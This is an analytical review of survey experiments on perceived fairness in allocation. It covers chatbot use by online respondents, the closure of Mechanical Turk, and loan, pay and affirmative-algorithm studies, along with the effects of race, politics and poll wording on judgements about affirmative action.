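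Real people can also use a chatbot for some of their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this in a July and August 2025 survey of 250 Americans about drones and privacy. They judged that under 10% of people on Prolific had used a chatbot for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Everyone they recruited had an approval rate above 98%, which is further evidence that approval history is a poor filter.

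Researchers found no chatbot use among 50 people on Prolific whom they had asked not to use AI. Chatbot use on Prolific was already low, so a group that small can't show how much the request helped. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers blocked copying and pasting, which reduced chatbot use but made the data worse. Some people who would have pasted a fluent answer probably typed a careless one instead.

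Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and other signs of chatbot use give very different figures. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some may have been moving their own text, so 45% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

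In a fairness survey, the written reasons are the answers most likely to come from a chatbot. Choosing between two plans takes one click, and few people would open a chatbot for that. Explaining the choice takes more effort, so respondents may be tempted to use one, especially when payment depends on writing something, as it did in 2020. A researcher coding the explanations could find a careful argument about past shares that the respondent never considered. Required text was once a good way to find people who had not read the case, but a chatbot can now write a relevant answer for them.

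### Repeating old surveys without Mechanical Turk

Nobody can now repeat the 2020 survey on Mechanical Turk, the Amazon platform that supplied its respondents. Mechanical Turk opened in 2005, and Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) state that it closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon gave 35 days' notice and no reason beyond "an assessment", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon named no official replacement.

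The closure affects much of the evidence on fair allocation, including the factorial survey of 747 workers by Hannan and colleagues. Repeating one of these surveys elsewhere changes the year, the respondents and the quality of the answers all at once, so different results may not reflect a change in public opinion.

The formula for random answers can help interpret a difference between the 2020 survey and a repeat. Suppose the repeat finds 83% for equity in the loan case and 24% in the college case, both further from 50% than in 2020. That would happen if 20% of the original workers had clicked at random and everyone in the new sample paid attention. If support for equity instead rose in both cases, cleaner data could explain the rise for the loans but not for the college places. Running the old questionnaire, word for word, on two of the remaining platforms would also help. If their results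 agree with each other but differ from those of 2020, a quirk of one platform is a less likely explanation.

The remaining platforms differ considerably. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* found that people from Prolific passed an average of 2.79 of three attention checks, compared with 2.52 for Pollfish, 2.36 for Qualtrics and 2.28 for Mechanical Turk. Prolific's 2026 study found that platforms with their own pool of respondents did better on nearly every measure than marketplaces that buy respondents from many suppliers. This difference was several times larger than the effect of AI agents or chatbot help. Prolific has its own pool, so this finding also suits the company, but the independent comparisons agree with it.

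Attentive respondents are not necessarily representative of the public. Cohen and colleagues describe a comparison of many platforms in which Prolific and CloudResearch had better data but less representative samples, while Lucid, a marketplace now owned by Cint, had worse data but more representative samples. Mechanical Turk did badly on both. A researcher testing whether naming race changes people's answers may reasonably choose attention over representativeness, but estimating what share of Americans supports equity requires both.

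### How crowd workers differ from the public

People on these platforms have chosen to take surveys for money, and many have taken a large number of them. According to Cohen and colleagues, early research found that Mechanical Turk workers were more liberal than the country as a whole and that very few were old. In their 2021 study, they set quotas for age but not for education. Of the 175 people from Mechanical Turk in their final sample, all had finished high school and 59% had at least a bachelor's degree. Opinions about reserving college places for first-generation students may well differ among people who never went to college.

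The mix of people on a survey platform can also change quickly. In July 2021 a blogger with an audience of mostly young women recommended Prolific as a way to earn money, which skewed the pool of participants. Two surveys run on the same platform a few months apart may therefore reach different kinds of people.

Researchers can correct for known differences between a sample and the population by weighting the answers. Suppose a sample is 70% Democratic and 30% Republican, and 50% of the Democrats and 20% of the Republicans choose equity. Overall support is 41%. If the two parties are the same size in the population, the researcher gives each party's answers half of the total weight, and the estimate falls to 35%. This works only if the survey recorded party and if the Democrats and Republicans who take paid surveys think like those who don't. They may not, partly because someone who has judged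 dozens of invented cases may recognise what a researcher is testing. *Testing the testing effect on prolific* lists such experience among the known problems with online samples.

Random sampling avoids much of this, because people can't volunteer for the survey. Pew Research Center, which recruits by home address, says that fake AI respondents threaten surveys people can sign up for, not its own. The method costs more, and those who agree to take part may still differ from those who refuse.

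Online platforms could instead demand stronger proof of identity. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry may refuse, which could bring back the sampling bias that online research had reduced. A survey about past discrimination by a government would then probably lose some of the people who experienced it.

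## Does knowing about race, gender or past disadvantage change what people call fair?

Mehrabi and colleagues named race in their housing case but had no version without it, so their survey can't show whether race changed anyone's answer. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* reports slightly older experiments that can show more. Researchers asked 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers how to divide a business loan. The first 200 had no personal details about the applicants, another 1,800 knew the applicants' race, and the other 1,800 knew their gender.

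### Dividing $50,000

Survey participants considered a loan officer with $50,000 to lend and two applicants who each asked for $50,000 to start a business. Each participant saw one of four pairs of loan repayment rates for the applicants, then rated three ways of dividing the money on a scale from 1 to 9. The officer could give it all to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, give each applicant $25,000, or divide it in proportion to their repayment rates.

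| Repayment rates | Proportional division | Distance from an equal split | Distance from giving the better payer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | $1,190 | $23,810 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | $6,818 | $18,182 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | $16,667 | $8,333 |

The proportional division works like the contribution rule, with a repayment record in place of hours worked.

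The researchers chose these divisions to test three definitions of fairness from computer science. The definitions were originally about choosing one person for a favourable decision, so the researchers adapted them to money that two people can share.

The definition known as treating similar people similarly requires that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is how much applicants x and y differ in ways that matter for the decision, M is what each one gets, and D is how much those results differ. The lender may not let D exceed d. An equal split always passes, because it makes D zero. The other two divisions pass only if the lender counts the gap in repayment rates as a large enough difference, and the definition doesn't include a way to decide how much that gap counts.

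Meritocratic fairness only forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one. Calibrated fairness is much stricter because it requires shares in proportion to merit, so applicants with repayment rates r₁ and r₂ must get r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂) of the money.

| Definition | All to the better payer | Equal | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating similar people similarly | If the applicants differ enough | Allowed | If the applicants differ enough |
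| Meritocratic fairness | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Calibrated fairness | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

### What the workers answered

The researchers ran the experiment without personal details in March 2018. A month later, they ran the race experiment, with a black man and a white man as the applicants, and randomly chose which of them had the better record. The gender experiment followed in February and March 2019, with a white man and a white woman.

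The next table lists the repayment rates at which workers gave one division a significantly higher average rating than another.

| Division rated higher | No details | White better payer, black rival | Black better payer, white rival | Male better payer, female rival | Female better payer, male rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional over equal | All but 55/50 | All but 55/50 | All but 55/50 | All but 55/50 | All but 55/50 |
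| Proportional over all to the better payer | 55/50, 70/40 | All four | 55/50, 70/40 | All four | All but 100/20 |
| Equal over all to the better payer | 55/50 | 55/50, 70/40 | 55/50 | 55/50, 70/40 | 55/50 |
| All to the better payer over equal | 90/10 | None | 90/10, 100/20 | None | 90/10, 100/20 |

Workers generally thought the proportional division was fairest. They rated giving everything to the better payer more favorably, relative to both alternatives, when that person was black or a woman.

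These results come from the journal version of *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, which corrects the 2018 preprint in two places. The preprint reported that workers who saw no personal details preferred proportional to equal shares at all four pairs of rates, but the journal version no longer reports this preference at 55/50. The preprint also reported that workers in the race experiment preferred the proportional division to giving the better payer everything at all four pairs, whatever his race. In the journal version, that preference disappears at 90/10 and 100/20 when the better payer is black. The second correction matters more because the preprint understates the effect of race.

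The researchers conclude that the public favours calibrated fairness, since it is the only definition that requires the proportional division. But the other two definitions can also allow that division, so a high rating for it doesn't count against them. None of the three divisions violates meritocratic fairness, so no pattern of ratings could have shown that people reject that definition. The researchers argue that people who prefer the meritocratic definition should rate everything it allows about equally, but someone can agree with what a rule forbids and still prefer some of the outcomes it permits.

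The proportional division was also the middle option every time, so workers who only wanted to avoid both extremes would have rated it highest without thinking about proportions. Testing a division of $35,000 and $15,000 at all four pairs of rates would have helped check this. If workers had liked that division as much as the exact proportion, the evidence for calibrated fairness would be weaker.

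Some of the gaps in the results are explained by how much the divisions differ in dollars. At 55/50, few people would care about the $1,190 between proportional and equal shares. At 90/10, the proportional division gives the better payer all but $5,000, which goes to someone with a 10% repayment rate. Some workers may have thought more about the lender's losses than about fairness between the applicants. Others may have reasoned that neither applicant could start a $50,000 business with half the money.

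### Is this support for affirmative action?

The researchers read the effects of race and gender as support for the principle of affirmative action. But the black or female applicant whom workers favoured also had the better repayment record. Affirmative action is controversial mainly when it prefers someone from a disadvantaged group over a person with an equal or better record, and nobody in these experiments faced that choice. None of the divisions gave the applicant with the worse repayment record more than half the money.

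When the black applicant had the weaker record, workers still rated the proportional division fairer than an equal split. At 70/40, the proportional division gave him $18,182, compared with $25,000 under an equal split. At 90/10, it gave him only $5,000. So workers were willing to give a white applicant more money for a better record, but they did not favour giving the black applicant nothing.

At 90/10, workers who saw no personal details preferred giving the better payer everything to splitting the money equally, and so did workers who saw a black better payer. The preference vanished when the better payer was white and his rival black. Workers may have disliked seeing a white man get all the money and a black man none, rather than having any special wish to reward a successful black borrower. The experiment can't separate these motives, because every change in the better payer's race also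 changed his rival's. Versions with two white men or two black men would help separate them.

Workers may also have seen the same record as a greater achievement when it belonged to a black applicant. Someone who assumes that black borrowers earn less or pay higher interest may be more impressed by a black borrower who always repays. This would be a way of measuring merit more accurately, so even people who opposed making up for past discrimination could favour the black applicant. The scenario mentioned no such obstacles, so workers would have had to assume them.

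### When one result is significant and another is not

The comparison also has a statistical problem. The researchers found a significant difference between two divisions when the better payer was black, but not when he was white. They call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another, but they report no test of the interaction itself.

Suppose workers who see a black better payer rate "all to him" 0.6 points above "equal", and workers who see a white better payer rate it 0.3 points above. If the standard error, the typical chance error in each estimate, is 0.25, then 0.6 is significant (0.6 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4, above the usual cut-off of 1.96) and 0.3 is not (0.3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2). But the effect of race is the difference between the two estimates, which is 0.3 with a standard error of

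√(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35.

Dividing 0.3 by 0.35 gives about 0.85, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. In this invented example, race may have made no difference, even though only one of the two results is significant.

At repayment rates of 70/40, 90/10 and 100/20, which preferences were significant changed with the applicants' race, and also with their gender. All six changes favoured giving all the money to the applicant with the higher repayment rate when that person was black or a woman. This consistency makes the results more convincing, because if identity made no difference, six changes would all point the same way only about one time in 32. Alkhathlan and colleagues found a similar pattern with scholarships, where more people approved of ranking students by grade when most of the high scorers were black. Identity probably affects these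 judgements, but the size of the effect is unknown without a direct test.

### When disadvantage changes how hard people work

The loan experiments gave no reason for the applicants' different records. In *Shallow Meritocracy* (2023), the economist Peter Andre studied what happens when people know the reason. He hired people on Mechanical Turk to collect email addresses and used a lottery to set their pay at either $0.50 or $0.10 per address. Workers who knew they would get $0.50 put in more effort, completing 16.8 tasks on average, compared with 5.0 for those who knew they would get $0.10.

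He then asked 653 other Americans, recruited to resemble the general population, to divide the joint earnings of two workers, one at each rate. Each person judged one real case and seven hypothetical ones, which ranged from one worker doing all the tasks to the other doing them all. They did not know which case was real, and Andre carried out some of their decisions about the real cases.

Half of the judges learned that the workers had found out their pay rates only after finishing. Both workers had therefore faced the same prospects, so any difference in effort came from the workers themselves. The other judges learned that the workers had known their rates from the start, so the low rate had discouraged one of them. A judge who wanted to make up for this discouragement would give the low-paid worker more in the second version than in the first.

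Judges gave the low-paid worker about the same share of the money whether he had known his rate (43.6%) or not (44.1%). The margin of error rules out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points from knowing the rate. Without any redistribution, his average share would have been 31.9%, so the judges did compensate him for the low rate itself, but not for the work he might have done at a higher rate.

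Correcting for the low pay rate could have greatly increased the low-paid worker's share. Suppose the well-paid worker completes 35 tasks and the other completes 15, or 30% of the total. Workers completed about 3.3 times as many tasks at the high rate of $0.50, so a judge could estimate that the low-paid worker would have completed about 50 at that rate. He would then deserve 50 ÷ (50 + 35), or 59%. Judges gave him 26% on average in this case, even when the workers had faced the same prospects. Knowing about the discouragement did not significantly change his share.

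Ignorance of how pay affects effort does not explain this result. When Andre asked judges how strongly pay affected effort, their average guess was a factor of 3.46, close to the true 3.33. He also told 274 other people that pay strongly influences effort and showed them comments from discouraged workers. This group gave the low-paid worker 43.5%.

### The uncertain counterfactual

Andre attributes part of the result to uncertainty about what a particular worker would have done in better circumstances. Someone judging the worker may know that most people work harder for more money and still suspect that this one would not have.

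To test this, Andre had new workers commit to a number of tasks at each pay rate before the lottery decided which commitment they had to keep. He then told some of 945 new judges how many tasks the low-paid worker would have done at $0.50. Judges gave the worker about 10 percentage points more when they learned that he would have matched his better-paid colleague than when they learned that higher pay would not have made him do more. Judges without this information treated him much like someone who would not have worked harder, so Andre says that disadvantaged people face a "burden of the doubt".

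Most judges were not persuaded even when they knew for certain what a worker would have done at the higher rate. Andre used a wider range of such cases to estimate how many people held each of four views. The table applies these views to the workers who completed 35 and 15 tasks and earned $19 between them. The second worker would have completed 35 tasks at the higher rate.

| What decides the pay | Estimated share of people | Low-paid worker's pay |
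|---|---|---|
| The work each person did | 40% | $5.70 |
| The work each would have done at the higher rate | 28% | $9.50 |
| What each has already earned | 16% | $1.50 |
| Equal pay for everyone | 15% | $9.50 |

Only the second group should respond to the new information, by raising the low-paid worker's share from 30% to 50%. If 28% of people do that and nobody else changes their answer, the average share should rise by 5.6 percentage points. In the experiment it rose by 5.4 points, from 28.0% to 33.4%, so the four views describe the answers well.

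It is defensible to reward people only for the work they did, because the worker who stopped after 15 tasks kept the time and energy that the other spent on 20 more. But if a lottery shouldn't determine what people deserve, it seems inconsistent to let it do so by changing how hard they work.

Andre also described a black employee who does not work hard for a promotion because his racist boss has never promoted anyone of colour. A white colleague works hard and gets the promotion and a $10,000 bonus. 42% of respondents gave the black employee some of the bonus, and his average share was 14%. When respondents learned that he would have worked just as hard under a fair boss, 65% gave him something and his average share rose to 28%. The same kind of information had a smaller effect in a similar case about someone who grew up poor and never worked hard.

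In these cases the disadvantage affects people through their own choices, whereas the housing case in the 2020 survey describes none. Andre's results therefore suggest that people are less willing to make up for disadvantage once it has changed someone's behaviour, especially when they can't tell how that person would otherwise have behaved. The results don't show that people ignore disadvantage in general.

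### Does it matter who created the disadvantage?

In a later experiment with 1,192 people, Andre varied how the unequal pay had come about. When he stressed that both workers had had an equal chance of the high rate, an estimated 13.1% of people based rewards on what the low-paid worker would have done in better circumstances. The estimate was 28.9% when the well-paid worker had turned down $0.30 each and taken $0.50 for himself, leaving $0.10 for the other. Unlike the loan researchers, Andre tested the difference between the versions directly and found it very unlikely to be due to chance.

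This is the clearest evidence here that the origin of a disadvantage affects how much people want to correct it. But the selfish worker had caused the harm and profited from it, so some judges may have wanted to punish him. When Andre gave one worker a 90% chance of the high rate and the other a 10% chance, without making either responsible, the figure was 17.9%, not significantly different from 13.1%. People may therefore care more about whether someone is to blame for a disadvantage than about whether the odds were unfair.

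Participants were also more generous when nobody had to give up existing pay. Andre asked another group to divide a new $20 bonus without changing the original earnings. The estimated share who considered what the low-paid worker would have done rose to 25.6%, and the share who left the existing inequality in place fell from 12.7% to 1.1%. Governments and colleges might therefore find more support for equity by adding houses or student places than by reallocating existing ones.

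### Differences that look legitimate

Few people in these experiments had any expertise in algorithms, but Tong and colleagues chose respondents who did. They wanted to know whether people still prefer equal results for two racial groups after learning that one group is harder for an algorithm to classify.

Researchers asked people to imagine that a hospital had trained one cancer-detection model only on patients of Race A and another only on patients of Race B. In one question, the first model was 88% accurate and the second 78%. Respondents then rated three versions of a joint system: one that was 88% accurate for both groups, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%. Across 28 questions, the researchers varied the accuracy of the separate models and how much training data each group had supplied.

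When the separate models were equally accurate, respondents rated both versions with equal accuracy above the unequal one. When they had no information about the separate models, they preferred the version with equal accuracy at the higher level to the other two. But when the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 percentage points, the version that kept the difference had the highest average rating.

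It is hard to tell why respondents preferred unequal accuracy. The version with 88% accuracy for both groups is no worse for Race A than the unequal version and detects cancer more accurately in Race B, so it is difficult to see how it could be less fair. Some respondents may have marked it down as unrealistic, since a model trained only on Race B had reached just 78%. The unequal version did significantly better than the version with 83% for both groups, but its lead over the 88% version was not statistically significant in most cases.

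Respondents could use the amount of training data to guess why accuracy differed between the groups. If Race A had 20 times as much data and the model worked better for Race A, the hospital could probably narrow the gap by collecting more data from Race B. If the model worked worse for Race A despite the extra data, cancer may be harder to detect in that group. The ratings partly fit this reasoning. The unequal version had the highest average rating in both situations, but its lead was usually significant only when the group with more data had the lower accuracy. As in the loan experiments, a significant result in one situation but not the other doesn't prove that the two differ.

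The respondents were far from typical of the public or of the patients such a system would serve. Tong and colleagues recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, student housing and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who began the survey, they kept 85, all aged between 21 and 42, and 52 of those rated their knowledge of machine learning above the scale's midpoint. Such people know that a model's accuracy depends on its data, but a less technical audience might see a 10-point gap simply as worse medical care for one race.

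Accuracy also differs from loans and houses because there is no fixed amount to divide, so a more accurate diagnosis for one patient need not make another's less accurate. People who accept unequal accuracy because one task is harder may still want equal numbers of houses. Someone who opposes taking houses from one group to help another could support improving cancer detection for the group whose detection is worst.

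### What people believe caused the gap

Beliefs about causes could explain all of these results. Andre's judges corrected for unequal pay rates, which the workers could not control, more readily than for unequal effort. Tong and colleagues' respondents tolerated a gap in accuracy when it seemed to come from a harder task. In the loan experiments, participants may have interpreted a good or bad repayment record differently depending on the borrower's race, though the researchers didn't ask what participants thought had caused the record.

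*Perceptions of Racial Gaps, their Causes, and Ways to Reduce Them* (Alesina, Ferroni and Stantcheva, 2024) measured such beliefs directly in a much larger survey, which questioned 11,403 black and white American adults between 2019 and 2023. Respondents disagreed more about the causes of racial gaps than about their size, and their beliefs about causes best predicted which policies they supported. White Republicans tended to attribute the gaps to individual effort and decisions, while black respondents and white Democrats more often attributed them to discrimination and other circumstances. Among 2,005 teenagers aged 13 to 17, views already differed by race and by the parents' party.

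People who oppose a policy may look for a cause that justifies their opposition, which could also produce a correlation like this. So Alesina and colleagues also showed some respondents one of three short videos. The videos about racial gaps in income or in children's chances of moving up changed how large people thought the gaps were, but not their views on policy. The third, about systemic racism and its consequences, increased support for both race-targeted policies and general redistribution. This is better evidence that beliefs about causes affect support, although a video with a clear message may also lead some people to give the answer they think the researchers want.

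*Misperceiving economic success* (2025) found a similar effect in a large American survey experiment that did not involve race. Receiving economic rewards changed how much people attributed success to effort rather than luck, and those beliefs affected how much inequality they accepted. People who had done well also preferred not to learn the real reasons for success.

But telling people about a cause doesn't always change their judgements. The judges in Andre's study knew why the low-paid workers had done less and still didn't compensate them, and Lima and colleagues found that describing historical injustice did not significantly change ratings of algorithms. People who read a general account of injustice can still doubt that it explains the case in front of them.

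The same doubt applies to the housing case. In the rebuilt version, 120 families from each group applied last year, and officials gave only 20 houses to the group they disfavoured. A fair lottery would have given that group about 50, so roughly 30 of its 100 refused families lost a house to discrimination. The other 70 would have missed out anyway. Nobody can tell which families were the victims, so a respondent who wants to compensate only them may choose equal shares instead.

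Researchers could test this by adding a version in which officials held a fair lottery, then secretly crossed out 30 winning families and gave their houses to the other group. The old shares would still be 80 and 20, but the inquiry could name every family that had lost a house. If many more people then supported giving those families priority, uncertainty about the victims would explain part of the opposition to equity. If support stayed the same, the opposition would have to come from something else, such as the disadvantage to this year's other applicants.

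## Who accepts an algorithm that favours groups wronged in the past?

Lima and colleagues asked whether people would accept an affirmative algorithm, a decision system that gives priority to groups discriminated against in the past. They recruited 1,193 Americans through Prolific for two experiments. In one, 598 people judged an algorithm that helps companies decide whom to interview. In the other, 595 people judged one that helps courts decide whom to release on bail before trial.

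Everyone read about an algorithm that had learned from past human decisions. It scored job applicants on their CVs and cover letters, or defendants on their risk of reoffending within two years. A quarter of the participants learned nothing more. The rest learned how the algorithm handled people with similar qualifications or criminal records:

- The affirmative algorithm was more likely to recommend members of groups that had suffered discrimination.
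- The discriminatory algorithm was more likely to recommend members of groups that had enjoyed favour.
- The equal-treatment algorithm was equally likely to recommend members of any group.

The text did not use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory". It also named no groups, so that the researchers could ask people afterwards which groups they had in mind.

Each experiment combined these four versions with three introductions, making 12 conditions of about 50 people. Some participants read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in hiring or bail decisions, then rated how fair those decisions are in their country. Others only gave the rating, and the rest did neither. Everyone then rated the algorithm's fairness and their trust in it from 0 to 6, and its objectivity and their support for it from −3 to 3.

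### Equal treatment came first

The table lists the differences between average fairness ratings, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Comparison | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment rated above affirmative | 1.22 | 1.99 |
| Equal treatment rated above discriminatory | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Equal treatment rated above no description | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| No description rated above affirmative | 0.55 | 0.85 |
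| Affirmative rated above discriminatory | 0.90 | 0.25 (not significant) |

These are large effects. The type of algorithm accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail. (The measure is partial eta squared, the variation an experimental factor explains divided by the sum of that and the unexplained variation.)

In hiring, people rated the affirmative algorithm, which favours the wronged group, clearly above the discriminatory one, which favours the privileged group. In bail they rated the two about equally badly, although the margin of error leaves room for the affirmative algorithm to lead by up to 0.6 points. Lima and colleagues analysed the experiments separately, but their figures allow a comparison. The affirmative algorithm's lead was 0.65 points larger in hiring than in bail, with a standard error of about 0.27. If the type of decision made no difference,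 chance would produce a gap that large only once or twice in 100 tries, so the type of decision probably matters.

In the 2020 survey, equity was the less popular choice when it took a house or a college place from someone else. One explanation is that people object to that loss, but the bail result complicates it. Releasing one defendant doesn't require a court to detain another, yet relative to equal treatment, people rated the affirmative algorithm worse for bail than for hiring. The researchers suggest that people see reoffending as a matter of individual choice, and that they may also think of the victims if a released defendant commits another crime. If so, favouring a group in bail decisions could still seem to harm someone.

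The wording may have made participants less willing to accept the affirmative algorithm. They read that it "was found to be" favouring certain groups, which sounds like a fault uncovered by an audit. People might respond better to a company that openly adopted such a policy, explained it and set a limit. The text also didn't say how much more likely a recommendation became, so readers could imagine anything from a tie-breaker to a quota.

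### Reading about injustice

No algorithm's ratings differed significantly between people who had read about past discrimination and people who had not. This is surprising for the affirmative algorithm, because past injustice is the main reason to want one.

Participants' ratings show that they had read the text. In the bail experiment, those who read it rated American bail decisions about half a point less fair on all four measures than those who rated them without reading it. In the hiring experiment, the text lowered only one of the four ratings, for whether the procedure is consistent and unbiased. So reading about injustice could persuade people that courts treat defendants unfairly without persuading them that an algorithm should favour the groups that courts had wronged.

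Many participants may also have needed no persuading, since on average they already considered both kinds of decision unfair.

The experiments could still have missed a modest effect. With about 50 people per condition and ratings this varied, a comparison between two introductions to the affirmative algorithm would reliably detect only a shift of at least about 0.9 points. In the hiring experiment, the researchers also did not randomly assign people to read the injustice text. They first recruited people for the two introductions without it, found no effect, and a week later recruited the people who would read it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the bail experiment, the researchers recruited everyone at the same time and still found no effect, which makes the delay a less likely explanation for the hiring result.

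### Politics and race

Participants placed their politics on a five-point scale from conservative to liberal. In the hiring experiment, liberals and conservatives agreed about the equal-treatment algorithm but disagreed about the discriminatory and affirmative ones. The more liberal participants were, the lower they rated the discriminatory algorithm on every measure. More liberal participants also trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, but they did not rate it significantly fairer or more objective.

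Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals rated the affirmative algorithm as positively as equal treatment, and that conservatives rated it as negatively as discrimination. Their tables support the claim about conservatives better than the claim about liberals. The following estimates for people at either end of the political scale combine the average ratings with the published effect of each step on that scale.

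| Hiring: estimated difference in points | Conservative | Liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: affirmative above discriminatory | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Support: affirmative above discriminatory | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| Fairness: equal treatment above affirmative | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Support: equal treatment above affirmative | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Conservatives saw little difference between favouring wronged groups and favouring privileged ones, while liberals saw a large difference. But liberals still rated equal treatment more than a point fairer than the affirmative algorithm, almost the same gap as among conservatives. Liberals' support for the two was closer to equal. People can support a measure that seems unfair to individual applicants because it corrects something worse, and measuring only fairness would have missed much of this political division.

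In the bail experiment, the clearest division was by race. Participants who were not white rated the affirmative algorithm higher than white participants did, by 0.79 points for fairness, 0.94 for trust, 0.94 for support and 1.06 for objectivity. The two groups' ratings of the other bail algorithms did not differ significantly. The researchers write that members of racial minorities favoured the affirmative algorithm as much as equal treatment, but this again seems inconsistent with the tables. If a third of each condition was not white, as in the whole sample, participants who were not white rated equal treatment about 1.4 points fairer than the affirmative algorithm, compared with about 2.3 points for white participants.

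Liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction in both experiments. The gap was smaller for bail than for hiring, but that difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that race matters more for bail, at least for trust. White and non-white participants trusted the affirmative hiring algorithm almost equally, but their trust in the bail algorithm differed by 0.94 points, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. The racial gap in support was already about half a point for hiring, and its increase for bail could be due to chance. The researchers think race comes to mind more readily in criminal justice, whereas debates about hiring also concern gender and sexual orientation.

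The "not white" category groups people with very different experiences. There were too few black, Asian and multiracial participants to estimate each group's views reliably, although Asian participants' views of the affirmative algorithm were closer to black participants' views than to white participants'. Men's rankings of the algorithms did not differ significantly from other participants' rankings in either experiment.

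Politics explained little of the variation in how fair people rated the algorithms. For hiring, the interaction between politics and the type of algorithm accounted for about 2% of that variation, compared with 19% for the type itself. People with the same politics disagreed with one another a great deal.

### Whom people had in mind

After rating the algorithm, participants wrote down which groups they considered historically marginalised in their country. Racial minorities came first by a wide margin.

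| Group named | Hiring | Bail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic groups | 79% | 84% | 81.6% |
| Women (or, in some answers, men) | 31% | 15% | 23.1% |
| People on low incomes | 10% | 21% | 15.6% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 15% | 10% | 12.8% |

In both experiments, liberals were more likely than conservatives to name racial groups, women and LGBTQ+ people. In the hiring experiment, each step towards the liberal end of the scale multiplied the odds of naming a racial group by about 1.6. White participants were less likely than others to name racial groups in the bail experiment, but not in the hiring one.

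Lima and colleagues believe these differences help explain the dispute. They draw on a theory that people make moral judgements by comparing a case with a template in which someone harms a vulnerable victim. On this theory, people who see different groups as vulnerable will disagree about whom an algorithm should favour, even if they have the same idea of fairness.

This is plausible, and it fits the finding by Alesina and colleagues that beliefs about the causes of racial gaps predict support for policies. But the researchers do not report testing whether people who named more groups rated the affirmative algorithm higher. They show that liberals named more groups and liked the algorithm better, and being liberal could explain both.

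The 81.6% figure also fits this explanation poorly. If four in five people name racial minorities as historically marginalised, most of those who disliked the affirmative algorithm must have named them too. They may believe that the discrimination has ended, or that it continues but a preference is the wrong remedy. Asking who was marginalised in the past doesn't show which of these views they hold. Researchers could follow up by asking which groups still face discrimination, how much, and whether they should get priority.

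### Political views and experience of the courts

An earlier study by some of the same researchers also found that politics mattered more than most personal characteristics. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans whether a bail algorithm could fairly use each of eight facts about a defendant, including the current charge, past offences, age and race. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

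The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative", so the two ends of the scale differed by about one point. The gap was widest for juvenile offences. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about how far an algorithm should go in using personal information, but they ranked the relevance of the eight facts in almost the same order, with the current charge near the top and race near the bottom.

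Experience of the courts had a narrower effect. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points less fair than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points less fair. Perhaps they had seen how an old record can count against somebody. But only about 48 participants had attended a hearing, and they may have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't record.

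The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Apart from politics, the researchers tested nine characteristics against eight facts, making 72 comparisons. Three were significant: the two about bail hearings, and one in which men rated the use of race slightly higher. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results in that many comparisons. Politics, however, was significant for seven of the eight facts.

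Participants' own race made no significant difference in that study, but opinions of the affirmative bail algorithm did differ by race. Both findings could be right, because people can agree that a court shouldn't count race against a defendant and still disagree about whether it should make up for having done so in the past. However, the 2022 study was too small to rule out modest racial differences.

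### How the wording of a poll changes the answer

In national polls, support for affirmative action depends heavily on what people think they are approving. For *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* (2026), YouGov asked 1,091 adult citizens in April 2026 for their opinion of "affirmative action programs", without explaining the term. Of these, 51% had a favourable opinion and 32% an unfavourable one. A few months earlier, Napolitan News Service (2025) had asked about the Supreme Court's ruling against "preferential admission to students based on race", which 72% supported and 19% disagreed with.

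Many people evidently like affirmative action but dislike racial preferences. Among Democrats, 81% had a favourable opinion of affirmative action programmes in the first poll and 59% supported the ruling in the second. If the Democrats in the two polls held similar views, at least 40% of them favoured both. They may think of affirmative action as outreach, training or scholarships, none of which requires a college to choose between applicants by race. Some may also have supported the ruling because they respect the Court.

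Preferences are also unpopular when a question offers merit as the alternative. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), 58% wanted colleges to admit students solely on merit, and 27% wanted preferences to ensure racial diversity. Almost as many, 57%, would still favour a purely merit-based system if it reduced the share of black students at Harvard to 1% or 2%.

Older polls come closer to isolating the effect of wording. In 2003, 63% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2003) that they favoured affirmative action programmes "designed to help blacks, women, and other minorities get better jobs and education". Support was 57% when the question mentioned "special preferences". A year earlier, only 24% had backed "every possible effort" to improve the position of minorities, even if that meant "preferential treatment".

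The drop to 24% may not be due to one unpopular phrase alone, because the earlier question also left out women, past discrimination and the term "affirmative action", and "every possible effort" is a very strong demand. The much smaller drop from 63% to 57% is better evidence about the word "preferences".

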